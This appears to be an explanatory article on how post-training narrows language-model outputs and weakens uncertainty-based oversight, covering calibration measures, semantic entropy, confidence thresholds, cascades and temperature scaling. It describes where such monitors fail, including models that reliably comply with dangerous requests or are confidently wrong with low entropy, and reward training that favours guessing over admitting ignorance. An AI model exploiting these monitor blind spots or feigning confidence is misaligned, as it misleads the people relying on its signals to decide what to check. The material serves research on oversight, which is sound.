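# How post-training narrows language model outputs, and what this does to uncertainty-based oversight

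## How a model's uncertainty is used to oversee it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers first train it on a very large amount of writing, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training is everything they do to the model afterwards, and it turns the model into an assistant that can answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. As a side effect, a post-trained model asked the same question ten times usually gives replies that are more alike than the base model's would be, and the probabilities behind them are usually closer to 0 and 1.

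This side effect matters to anyone supervising such a model because people cannot read every answer and must choose which ones to check. Uncertainty-based oversight uses signs of doubt in the output to decide what to block, what to check and what to pass to a person. "Doubt" here means only something measurable, either that the model gives sizeable probability to more than one answer or that its reply contains a hedge. Researchers disagree about how post-training affects these signs. Some hold that tuning for reward breaks them. Others think the information survives in a distorted form, and a third group argues that developers will get trustworthy confidence only if they reward it during training.

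### From probabilities to an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given stretch of text it computes a score, the logit $z$, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(t)=\frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the likeliest tokens, and a higher one evens out the odds.

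*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model continuing the text "So long and thanks for". The model assigns the next token a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The software draws one token at random in those proportions, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "all", the probability of "the" is 0.77. The probability of a longer passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. These products soon become tiny, so practitioners instead add log probabilities (logprobs), where zero means certainty. The logprob of "all the" is −0.82 + (−0.26) = −1.08.

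Because each token is a random draw, two runs on the same question can end in different answers. Entropy measures how spread out the possible outcomes are:

$$H=-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain. With three possible outcomes, it is highest when all three are equally likely, at $\ln 3$, or about 1.10 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Entropy collapse is a large fall in entropy during post-training. As a result, users see mode collapse, where repeated samples give nearly the same answer.

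### The stages of post-training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on post-training, compares a base model with a tuned one on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

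Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect example prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers. The loss is the same as in pre-training. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives it as the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens that came next in the data. Training raises the probability of each token in the example answers, so the model still learns a distribution over text, but over a narrower kind of text.

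Preference tuning uses pairs of whole answers, each with a judgement of which answer is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgements. They then use it to score answers the language model generates, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but works without reinforcement learning, by training the language model on the pairs themselves. Lambert points out that both methods, unlike imitation, also teach the model what to avoid.

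Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program. For example, the model attempts a maths problem, and the program returns 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. A common version draws a group of attempts at each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Lambert, whose team coined the term in late 2024, says developers have since rapidly increased the computing power they use for this stage. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, two families of openly documented models, go through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Human preferences can have only an indirect influence on such a pipeline. For example, part of OLMo 3's preference data is 125,000 pairs in which a large model wrote the "better" answer and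 a much smaller one wrote the "worse".

### What an overseer can read

The first kind of signal is the token probabilities themselves. Long answers have low total probability whatever their quality, so overseers commonly take the geometric mean over the $m$ tokens of the answer, as in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025):

$$c=\exp\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \ln p(t_i\mid x,t_{<i})\Big)$$

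where $x$ is the question and $t_{<i}$ stands for the tokens already written. This costs nothing beyond the run that produced the answer. It does require access to the numbers, and outsiders often lack it. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error that a request for them can draw from the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

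Agreement among repeated samples needs only the text. The overseer asks the same question several times and takes the share of the commonest answer as the confidence. The assumption underneath, that answers which recur are more often right, has a name, the "consistency hypothesis", from *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025). Simple counting fails when the answers are sentences, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by sorting the samples into groups that share a meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. Semantic entropy is then the entropy over the groups:

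$$SE(x)=-\sum_{k} P(C_k\mid x)\,\ln P(C_k\mid x)$$

Here $P(C_k\mid x)$ is the probability of meaning group $C_k$. When logprobs are unavailable, the share of samples in that group can serve as an estimate. The resulting count-based semantic entropy is zero when every sample falls into the same group. The single-cluster rate is the share of questions for which this happens.

The method is meant to catch errors that vary with the random draw. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib acts on might answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, on one run and KRAS G12D on the next. Across 30 combinations of model and task, with ten samples per question, semantic entropy ranked answers better than entropy over exact wordings, with an AUROC of 0.790 against 0.691 (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect). All the models in that comparison had been through some post-training, so repeated sampling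 was still informative afterward, at least in that generation of chat models. The method requires ten runs per question instead of one, plus the comparisons between answers.

An overseer can also use what the model writes about its own answer. Stated confidence is a probability or a hedge in the reply, such as "about 70%" or "I think", and abstention is a reply such as "I don't know". Both take little extra computation and work through any chat window. But the model generates a stated probability the same way it generates any other text, and the number shifts with the wording of the request. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that models tend towards high, round figures and hedge less than people do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common training and grading practices favour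 guessing over admitting ignorance.

### What a sign of doubt sets off

Most systems compare the signal with a threshold. In the simplest arrangement, selective prediction, the system answers when its confidence passes the threshold and otherwise declines. The share of questions it answers is its coverage, and raising the threshold trades coverage for accuracy. Chow's rule gives the best threshold. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and $\lambda$ for declining, the system should answer when the probability of being right is at least $1-\lambda$. An operator who considers declining a fifth as bad as an error would set the threshold at 0.8. This threshold depends only on the penalties, so the rule gives good decisions only if answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

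A system can also respond to low confidence by passing the query to a stronger model instead of refusing to answer. In the cascades that *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) describes, a cheap model handles every query first. If its confidence, usually computed from token probabilities, clears a threshold, the system uses its answer. Otherwise, the query goes to an expensive model. One such system reduced use of the strongest model by as much as 82.5%. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) adds a second, lower threshold. The cheap model still answers when its confidence is above the upper threshold, and the system passes the query on when confidence falls between the two. Below the lower threshold, the system abstains immediately, which saves the cost of querying more models.

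In other systems, high uncertainty triggers a document search or a warning to the user. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* proposes semantic entropy as a safety gate in medical work. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools, can also ask the user a clarifying question, revise their plan, or hand the task to a person. Lin and colleagues stress that these responses suit different kinds of uncertainty, since a question to the user helps when the instruction is ambiguous but wastes time when the user doesn't have the missing fact either. Handing the task over is worthwhile only if the person is likely to do enough better to justify the burden of asking. A warning is also of little use if it arrives after the agent has already done the damage, for example by deleting files.

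### One question before and after tuning

Suppose a model is asked what year a small bridge opened. Before tuning, it gives three candidate years probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After tuning, it gives the same years probabilities of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| What the overseer reads | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top answer | 0.60 | 0.98 |
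| Log probability of the top answer | −0.51 | −0.02 |
| Entropy over the three answers | 0.90 nats | 0.11 nats |
| Most likely split of ten samples | 6, 3, 1 | 10, 0, 0 |
| Chance that all ten samples agree | 0.6% | 82% |

An operator who sends every answer with a probability below 0.8 to a reviewer would have caught this answer before tuning but would now let it through. Sampling does no better. Before tuning, ten samples that split six, three and one give a semantic entropy of 0.90. After tuning, other answers still have a 2% probability, but all ten samples agree about four times out of five, which gives an entropy of zero. The sampler's settings can hide the remaining doubt every time. Farquhar and colleagues used a common setting, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If a single token decides the year, a candidate at 0.98 is then the only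 one the software can draw.

These numbers do not determine how the model describes its confidence in words, and it could have added "probably" in both cases or in neither. If one of the three outputs is an abstention, however, they do determine how often the model abstains. For example, if the 0.1 belonged to "I don't know" instead of a year, users would get that reply once in ten tries before tuning and once in two hundred afterwards.

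The table doesn't show how often the top answer is right, which we need to know to tell whether anything has gone wrong. If tuning made the model better at dating bridges, 0.98 may be justified. If the top answer to questions like this was right 60% of the time before tuning and still is, four in ten of these answers are errors that nobody will review.

### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated when its numbers are true as frequencies, so that answers held at 70% are right 70% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

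$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{M}\frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_b)-\mathrm{conf}(B_b)\big|$$

Lower is better, though the result depends somewhat on how many bins the evaluator chooses.

Discrimination is a matter of order: do wrong answers get lower scores than right ones? AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that they do, for a right answer $i$ and a wrong answer $j$ picked at random:

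$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(c_i>c_j\mid i\text{ right},\,j\text{ wrong})$$

with ties counting as half.

A score can lose its calibration and still rank answers equally well. Suppose half of all questions are like the one about the bridge, with the top answer at 0.6 and right 60% of the time, and half are easier, with the top answer at 0.9 and right 90% of the time. ECE is zero and AUROC is 0.70. If tuning moves 0.6 to 0.98 and 0.9 to 0.999 without changing accuracy, ECE rises to 0.24. AUROC is still 0.70 because the harder questions still score lower, and an operator can restore the old decisions by moving the threshold from 0.8 to 0.99. If tuning instead moves both groups to 0.999, ECE is about the same, at 0.25, but AUROC falls to 0.5 and no threshold can separate the groups.

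So a report that calibration got worse doesn't show whether the damage can be repaired. The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one number fitted on questions with known answers. This can widen or narrow the gaps between scores, but it can't restore a difference that the scores no longer contain. Good calibration alone also proves little, as Lin and colleagues note. A system that gave every answer in the example a score of 0.75 would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would not help anyone choose which answers to check.

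In real models, ECE can worsen while AUROC improves. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) turned semantic entropy into a confidence score and tested a Llama model on four question sets before and after RLVR. Average ECE worsened from 0.173 to 0.186, while average AUROC improved from 0.747 to 0.767. Both changes are small, and a Qwen model in the same study barely changed on either measure.

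Some measures, called proper scoring rules, reward both properties at once. They score a stated probability so that the average score is best when the stated probability is the true one. A familiar example is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.38 for stating 0.98. The pre-training loss is also a proper scoring rule, but a plain reward for correct answers is not, because it doesn't depend on confidence.

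### Errors that come without doubt

All of these methods detect when a model is unsure, so they give no warning of an error or harmful act about which the model is sure. Farquhar and colleagues note that their method does not address models that are confidently wrong because training systematically produced dangerous behaviour, faulty reasoning or misleading answers. If a model reliably complies with a dangerous request, ten samples of its response will match, and their semantic entropy will be as low as when the model is asked for the capital of France.

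*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they have the knowledge to give the right one. A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), took trivia questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, put them in other, harmless wordings, and examined the errors that appeared. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, and error-reduction methods that did well on average did disproportionately badly on them. High-certainty errors appeared in both instruction-tuned models and models that had only been pre-trained, so some exist before post-training narrows a model's outputs.

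## The view that tuning for reward breaks calibration

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, and suppose that everything a model has learned supports A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. How often the model should answer A depends on the training objective. If it gives A with frequency $q$, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then

$$\text{expected reward}=0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q$$

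$$\text{expected log loss}=-0.6\ln q-0.4\ln(1-q)$$

The reward increases with $q$ up to $q=1$, so the best policy is to answer A every time. Log loss, the pre-training objective, is lowest at $q=0.6$. Moving from 0.6 to 0.98 raises the reward from 0.52 to about 0.60, but it also raises the log loss from 0.67 to 1.58, because the loss is severe whenever B is right. This is the harmful version of the bridge example, in which confidence rises and accuracy stays the same.

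The same arithmetic applies to preference tuning, except that the model is rewarded for a judge's approval instead of correctness. RLHF usually adds a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which can keep $q$ between 0.6 and 1, but nothing in the reward itself favours 0.6.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, released in November 2025 by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, makes the most developed case for this view. Its theory explains why a base model's confidence in whole answers should match its accuracy, and why that explanation no longer applies after reward training.

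### Why log loss produces calibrated answers

Pre-training scores tokens, whereas an overseer cares about what the answer means. The theory therefore starts by grouping answers. A function $B$ puts every text the model could write in reply to question $x$ into a group. In the experiments, a group holds all the texts that give the same answer, much as in semantic entropy. The probability of a group is the total over its texts:

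$$\pi_k(x)=\sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k}p(z\mid x)$$

The model's confidence is the probability of its largest group of answers. The theory covers only the calibration of this probability, not of those for the model's second and third choices.

Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every text in the top group by the same factor, then rescaling so that the total is one, could bring 0.7 down to 0.6 and lower the log loss by about 0.023 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type lowers its expected loss, a property they call local loss optimality.

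The proof uses the slope of the log loss as one begins to adjust the answers held at a given confidence. This slope equals the gap between confidence and accuracy at that level, so if the slope is zero, there is no gap. In an approximate version, if no such adjustment could reduce the loss by more than 0.005 nats per question, the average gap is at most 0.05.

The theory implies that real models are calibrated only if pre-training has already made every easily learned adjustment that would lower their loss. This assumption is plausible for language models because their developers watch the loss on new text and stop training before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers often care only about the error rate and keep training past that point, which may be why some classifiers are badly overconfident. The assumption remains informal, and nobody has proved it for a real training run.

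It remains to say which adjustments are easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so it can't rescale whole answers directly. To get the same effect it has to multiply each candidate token's probability by

$$1+(e^{\tau}-1)\,g$$

and then rescale. Here $\tau$ sets the size of the correction at the model's current confidence, and $g$ is the chance that an answer continuing from that token will end up in the top group. The correction is simple if the model can work out $g$. For "What is the capital of France?" it can do so before writing anything. For a long maths problem it usually can't, since the final answer depends on steps it hasn't written yet.

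This argument implies a testable condition, which is that a base model should be calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. Checking this requires no answer key, because the model only has to predict what it would say, right or wrong. Base models should therefore be calibrated when they answer directly, but often not when they reason first. The argument doesn't predict calibration for models trained with RLHF, DPO or RLVR, because it depends on log loss throughout.

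### What the experiments found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models, from about 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, in base and instruct (post-trained) versions. They used four sets of questions:

- GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which is mostly competition-level maths
- TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions
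- SimpleQA, a set of factual questions selected to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o

Each prompt included five examples and called for a short answer, a full sentence or, in maths, some reasoning followed by an answer. The researchers drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1 and used the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. They checked whether that answer was right and measured the mismatch between confidence and accuracy with a smoothed version of ECE.

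Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or a sentence. Size made no visible difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. Many of the instruct models were miscalibrated, typically towards overconfidence. OpenAI had reported a similar contrast in 2023 for GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The Qwen3 results on OpenMathInstruct-2 give an idea of the size of the effect:

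| Calibration error | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, full sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, reasoning first | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Instruct, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Instruct, full sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Instruct, reasoning first | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

The short-answer figures for the instruct models are somewhat suspect. An error of 0.94 is possible only if nearly all samples agree on answers that are nearly always wrong. Qwen models often wrote out their reasoning even when told to reply in a single word, and the researchers used a length rule to filter out such replies. Some of the 0.94 may come from replies the rule missed. The full-sentence figures of about 0.5 don't depend on that rule and are still some 15 to 30 times the base models' errors.

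A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B gives more direct evidence about the cause. The version trained with SFT and then DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base version and the version trained only with SFT were better calibrated. The theory predicts this pattern, since SFT keeps the log loss and DPO replaces it. But the comparison covers only one model family, and the DPO stage introduced new data along with the new objective, so the comparison can't fully separate their effects.

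The researchers also tested the mechanism. For each of five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model, they trained a small add-on to predict the model's distribution of final answers directly from a GSM8K question. Where the add-on could imitate that distribution closely, the model's calibration error was low. The add-on did poorly for models that reasoned first and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences, and calibration error was high in those cases. The result rests on only fifteen data points, but it is harder to explain away than the before-and-after comparisons because it concerns the specific condition in the theory.

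### When the model reasons first

In chain-of-thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Base models that did this on maths questions became *under*confident. Suppose that on each of a hundred problems, 35 of the 50 chains reach the right answer and the other 15 reach various wrong ones. The most common answer is right every time, but its share is only 0.7, so the calibration error is 0.3. Nakkiran and colleagues describe this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but had only a weak plurality.

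The error comes partly from taking a vote. In this example, a randomly chosen chain would be right 70% of the time, so 0.7 is a fair estimate for an operator who uses a single answer. An operator who uses the majority answer with that figure would send too many good answers to a reviewer, which wastes the reviewer's time but is less dangerous than accepting bad answers.

Instruct models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 problems. In the table, the slogan "chain-of-thought breaks calibration" fits the 8B base model, whose calibration error rose from about 0.02 to 0.20 with reasoning. It doesn't fit the instruct version, whose error was 0.51 when it answered in a sentence and 0.13 when it reasoned. With reasoning, the instruct model was also better calibrated than the base model. So the damage from tuning and reasoning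 doesn't simply add up, and reasoning may well help deployed models, nearly all of which have been through post-training.

Some evidence for this comes from models that answer questions about images. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) compared post-trained models with and without chain-of-thought, drawing ten answers to each question. With chain-of-thought, agreement among the answers remained a reliable way to rank right answers above wrong ones, and often improved, but the token probabilities of the final answer became less reliable. By the time a model writes its answer, the reasoning has usually determined what it will be, so the probability is high whether or not the reasoning was sound. An overseer should therefore resample the whole chain each time, because resampling only the final answer would mostly repeat the same conclusion.

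Agreement between answers has its own weakness in reasoning models, because their wrong answers can be more likely to match. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, using the same weights, so differences in training can't explain the results. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), and the median increase was 13 percentage points. On a set of competition maths problems, for example, the 8B model's chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also changes which problems a model gets wrong, so the comparison was repeated using only problems on which both modes made at least two errors. The increase remained in all nine comparisons with enough such problems.

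This is consistent with the underconfidence on GSM8K, where most sampled answers are correct and the wrong ones vary, because Althoubi looked only at how the wrong answers are distributed. Reasoning also lowered the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. An overseer of a reasoning model therefore has fewer errors to catch, but disagreement among samples is less likely to reveal the ones that remain.

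### How far the argument reaches

The theory's guarantee of calibration does not extend to reward-trained models, but this does not prove that they are miscalibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that such a model could still be calibrated. In the two-answer example, reward training moves $q$ towards 1, but may stop long before $q$ gets there. Yu and colleagues measured small changes after RLVR, including almost none in a Qwen model, which shows that a round of reward training need not do much harm.

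The arithmetic at the start of this section applies only to rewards that depend solely on whether the answer is right. It doesn't cover the extra reward that Yu and colleagues later added in training to make agreement among samples informative about correctness, or the proper scoring rules that other developers use as rewards.

Agreement can remain useful even where calibration fails. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that accuracy rises with agreement over 36 combinations of reasoning model and dataset. This is evidence that agreement helps distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, which is enough to decide which answers to check first, but it is not evidence of calibration.

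How much reward contributes to miscalibration is also disputed. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning (here, SFT) significantly damaged calibration and that subsequent RLHF had little further effect. This looks like the reverse of the Mistral result. It also fits poorly with the abstract in which Nakkiran and colleagues blame "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, although their theory predicts that any training on log loss produces calibration.

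The details of the 2023 study suggest a way to reconcile them. The harm from SFT was worse with poorly distributed synthetic data, and it grew as tuning went on. Updating only a small set of added weights reduced it. The theory guarantees calibration only on questions that resemble the training text, and only if the loss on new examples of such text is near its minimum. SFT on a narrow set of examples can violate both conditions even though it uses the same loss as pre-training. So the switch from log loss to reward doesn't explain all of the damage to calibration, part of which probably comes from narrow data and overfitting.

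A base model can fail the same condition. The researchers expect a base model to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because a model that faithfully reproduces what people write about those topics will often be confidently wrong.

*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) also points to overfitting, based on a comparison of the base and RLHF-tuned chat versions of Llama 2. The base model was already well calibrated on a single wording of a question, and varying the wording improved its calibration only slightly. The chat model's answers depended more on the wording. Ten samples from such a model on one prompt can agree closely even when a paraphrase might have produced a different answer.

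Results from commercial models fit the view but can't establish it. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the same measure, with 50 samples per question, to five such models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On SimpleQA, the calibration errors ranged from 0.18 to 0.52. Claude's most common answer made up 84% of its samples on average, but was right 48% of the time. Hard questions alone are unlikely to explain the errors, because base models did well on the same question set in the Apple experiments. But the base versions of these models are not public, so nobody outside the companies can check how well calibrated they were before tuning.

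Part of such an error could come from how confidence is measured. Picking the most frequent answer and reporting its frequency in the same samples overstates confidence, because an answer can come first partly by chance. Wang and colleagues removed this bias by choosing the answer on 25 samples and measuring its share on the other 25. The errors on SimpleQA fell by 0.02 or less, so the overconfidence is real.

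A model's samples can largely agree and still often be wrong. On a graduate-level science test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the entries where at least 80% of its samples agreed. Althoubi cautions that students on a graduate course produced these runs and that nobody logged the exact model versions, so the figure is approximate. The test was also multiple-choice, and some of the agreement reflected an option's position in the list. Of the models tested on those questions, GPT-4.1 had the highest average agreement and the weakest correlation between agreement and correctness.

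A low calibration error can mislead in the other direction. If all of a model's samples agree on every question, its confidence is always 1, so its calibration error equals its error rate, which is only 0.05 at 95% accuracy. As models improve, their calibration error on a fixed set of questions will tend to fall for this reason alone.

The argument also applies only to confidence measured as the share of samples that give the most common answer. In the two-answer example, a model that always answers A can still retain the information that made A 60% likely to be correct. Rewarding correct answers gives the model no incentive to reveal that information through sampling, but doesn't require the model to lose it. The model might still state 60% if asked for a probability, a possibility that Nakkiran and colleagues leave open.

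## The view that the information survives in a distorted form

The earliest evidence for this view comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The paper mostly studied base models, but it also tested assistants that Anthropic had trained from those models with RLHF. The assistants' probabilities appeared badly miscalibrated, but dividing every logit by 2.5 largely fixed this on three different evaluations. A single divisor could not have done this if tuning had raised confidence on some questions and lowered it on others. The result suggests that tuning had multiplied the logits by a roughly constant factor, which makes a model look more confident about everything but preserves the differences between questions.

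Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix. Developers have since added RLVR and put far more computing power into reinforcement learning, so the experiment is evidence about assistants from 2022 but can't establish how current ones behave.

### One temperature for a whole model

Temperature scaling changes $T$ in the formula that turns logits into probabilities and leaves the model's weights alone. When there are two options, only the gap $d$ between their logits matters:

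$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

Suppose a base model choosing between two options gives its preferred one a probability of 0.70, which corresponds to a logit gap of 0.85. If tuning multiplies every logit by 2.5, the gap grows to 2.12 and the probability rises to 0.89. Setting the temperature to $T=2.5$ divides the gap by the same factor and returns the probability to 0.70.

In practice nobody knows the factor in advance. The operator collects $n$ questions with known answers $y_i$ and chooses the temperature with the lowest average log loss:

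$$T^*=\arg\min_{T>0}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\ln p(y_i\mid x_i,T)$$

Changing the temperature doesn't change which option scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. With two options, the ranking of questions by confidence stays the same too, because dividing every question's logit gap by the same temperature keeps the larger gaps larger. All the information in the repaired score was therefore already in the distorted one.

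With more than two options, scaling the logits can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose a tuned model gives its top answer 0.69 on one question, with nearly all the rest on a single alternative, and gives its top answer 0.82 on another, with 0.06 on each of three alternatives. Dividing the logits by 2 lowers the 0.69 to 0.60 but the 0.82 to 0.55, because the three weak alternatives together gain more probability than the single strong one. The second question now looks riskier than the first. If tuning doubled the logits, this restores the original order and helps the operator, but if tuning did something else, the new order may be worse.

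### Where a single temperature fails

Scaling can't restore differences that training erases or that are lost to rounding. Dividing the logits by 2.5 would turn two-option probabilities of 0.9996 and 0.9999 into 0.96 and 0.98, but software that reports three decimals gives 1.000 for both.

Truncation also hides uncertainty, as when a provider reports only the few most likely tokens. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) computed a "branching factor", the exponential of the average entropy per token, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B writing stories, it was 8.2 when they counted only the top 100 tokens and 17.9 when they counted the top 5,000. For the tuned version, it was 3.1 and 6.0. Even a cut-off of 100 tokens therefore roughly halved the branching factor in both versions.

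A temperature fitted on one kind of question may also not suit another. A model that is right less often on a new set of questions needs a higher temperature there, and this can't be learned from the old questions. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fitted temperatures for Llama 3.1 8B on each of four question-answering datasets and tested them on the others. On average, ECE was 0.089 higher on unfamiliar datasets than on the ones used for fitting. A temperature of 2.5 suited all three of Kadavath and colleagues' evaluations, perhaps by luck, or perhaps because RLHF in 2022 distorted confidence more evenly.

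### The base model as a reference

Questions with known answers are expensive to produce in fields such as medicine, where an expert has to write them. Since base models are often well calibrated, an operator could do without such questions and adjust the tuned model until its confidence resembles the base model's. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a method for doing this with multiple-choice questions in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*.

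The obvious method, choosing the temperature that best matches the two models' probabilities over all questions, makes the tuned model underconfident because the models disagree on some questions. Suppose the base model gives option A 0.70 and the other three options 0.10 each, while the tuned model gives B 0.91 and the others 0.03 each. No temperature can put A ahead of B, so the closest match is 0.25 for every option, which requires an infinite temperature. Such questions raise the temperature fitted to the whole set. Also, the base model's 0.70 reflects its confidence in A, so it isn't a good guide to whether the tuned model is right about B.

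Luo and colleagues therefore used only the questions on which both models choose the same option. They tested the method on medical exam questions with three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, taken from successive stages of one post-training pipeline:

| Post-training so far | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.9% | 4.6% |
| SFT and DPO | 25.1% | 5.4% |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 25.2% | 6.0% |

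A single number, fitted without an answer key, removed most of the error at every stage. RLVR added almost no error in this pipeline, and the error could still be corrected afterward, which offers some reassurance about the warning from 2022. But developers now run much heavier RLVR.

The reference model doesn't have to be the one the tuned model was trained from. With Gemma 3 12B as the base model, the same method reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%, and two other small base models did nearly as well. An unrelated model supplies a sensible overall level of confidence, but it can't show which questions GPT-4o in particular is likely to get wrong. The differences in confidence between questions still come from GPT-4o's own probabilities. The method is therefore only as good as the differences that remain after tuning, and measurements of token probabilities in other tuned models are more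 direct evidence about those.

Most questions that people ask a model are open-ended. For free-form answers, Tan and colleagues gave the tuned model's reply to its base model and averaged the probabilities the base model assigned to the reply's tokens. On TriviaQA, this reduced ECE from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 0.21 to 0.03 for OLMo 2 7B.

On three other datasets the error fell but remained between 0.16 and 0.32. On the same datasets, temperature scaling with known answers gave errors between 0.05 and 0.13. This may be partly because an average over tokens isn't the probability of an answer. Once a model has written the first half of a name, the second half is nearly certain, and this raises the average whether or not the name is right.

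Both teams also report that their repaired scores improve selective prediction, because accuracy rises among answers that score above a given threshold. This is useful to an operator who has already fixed the threshold, but it is weaker evidence that the repaired scores rank answers better. An overconfident model puts more of its answers above any threshold, including more of the bad ones. Lowering every score would raise accuracy at a fixed threshold simply because the system would answer fewer questions. A fairer test of ranking would compare accuracy at equal coverage, meaning when the same share of questions is answered.

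### Reading doubt from inside the model

At each position in the text, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. The output layer turns the final hidden state into logits, which determine the output probabilities. Information that has become hard to read in the probabilities may still be present in the hidden states. Researchers usually look for it with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict something from the hidden states.

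In an early method similar to such a probe, Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to a model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, the chance that the model's answer would be right. The training targets came from 30 sampled answers per question. For a 52-billion-parameter model, the prediction had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. On a set of grade-school maths questions, the AUROC was only 0.62 after training on trivia, and 0.75 after training on several kinds of task that did not include that maths set. The predictions were often poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks.

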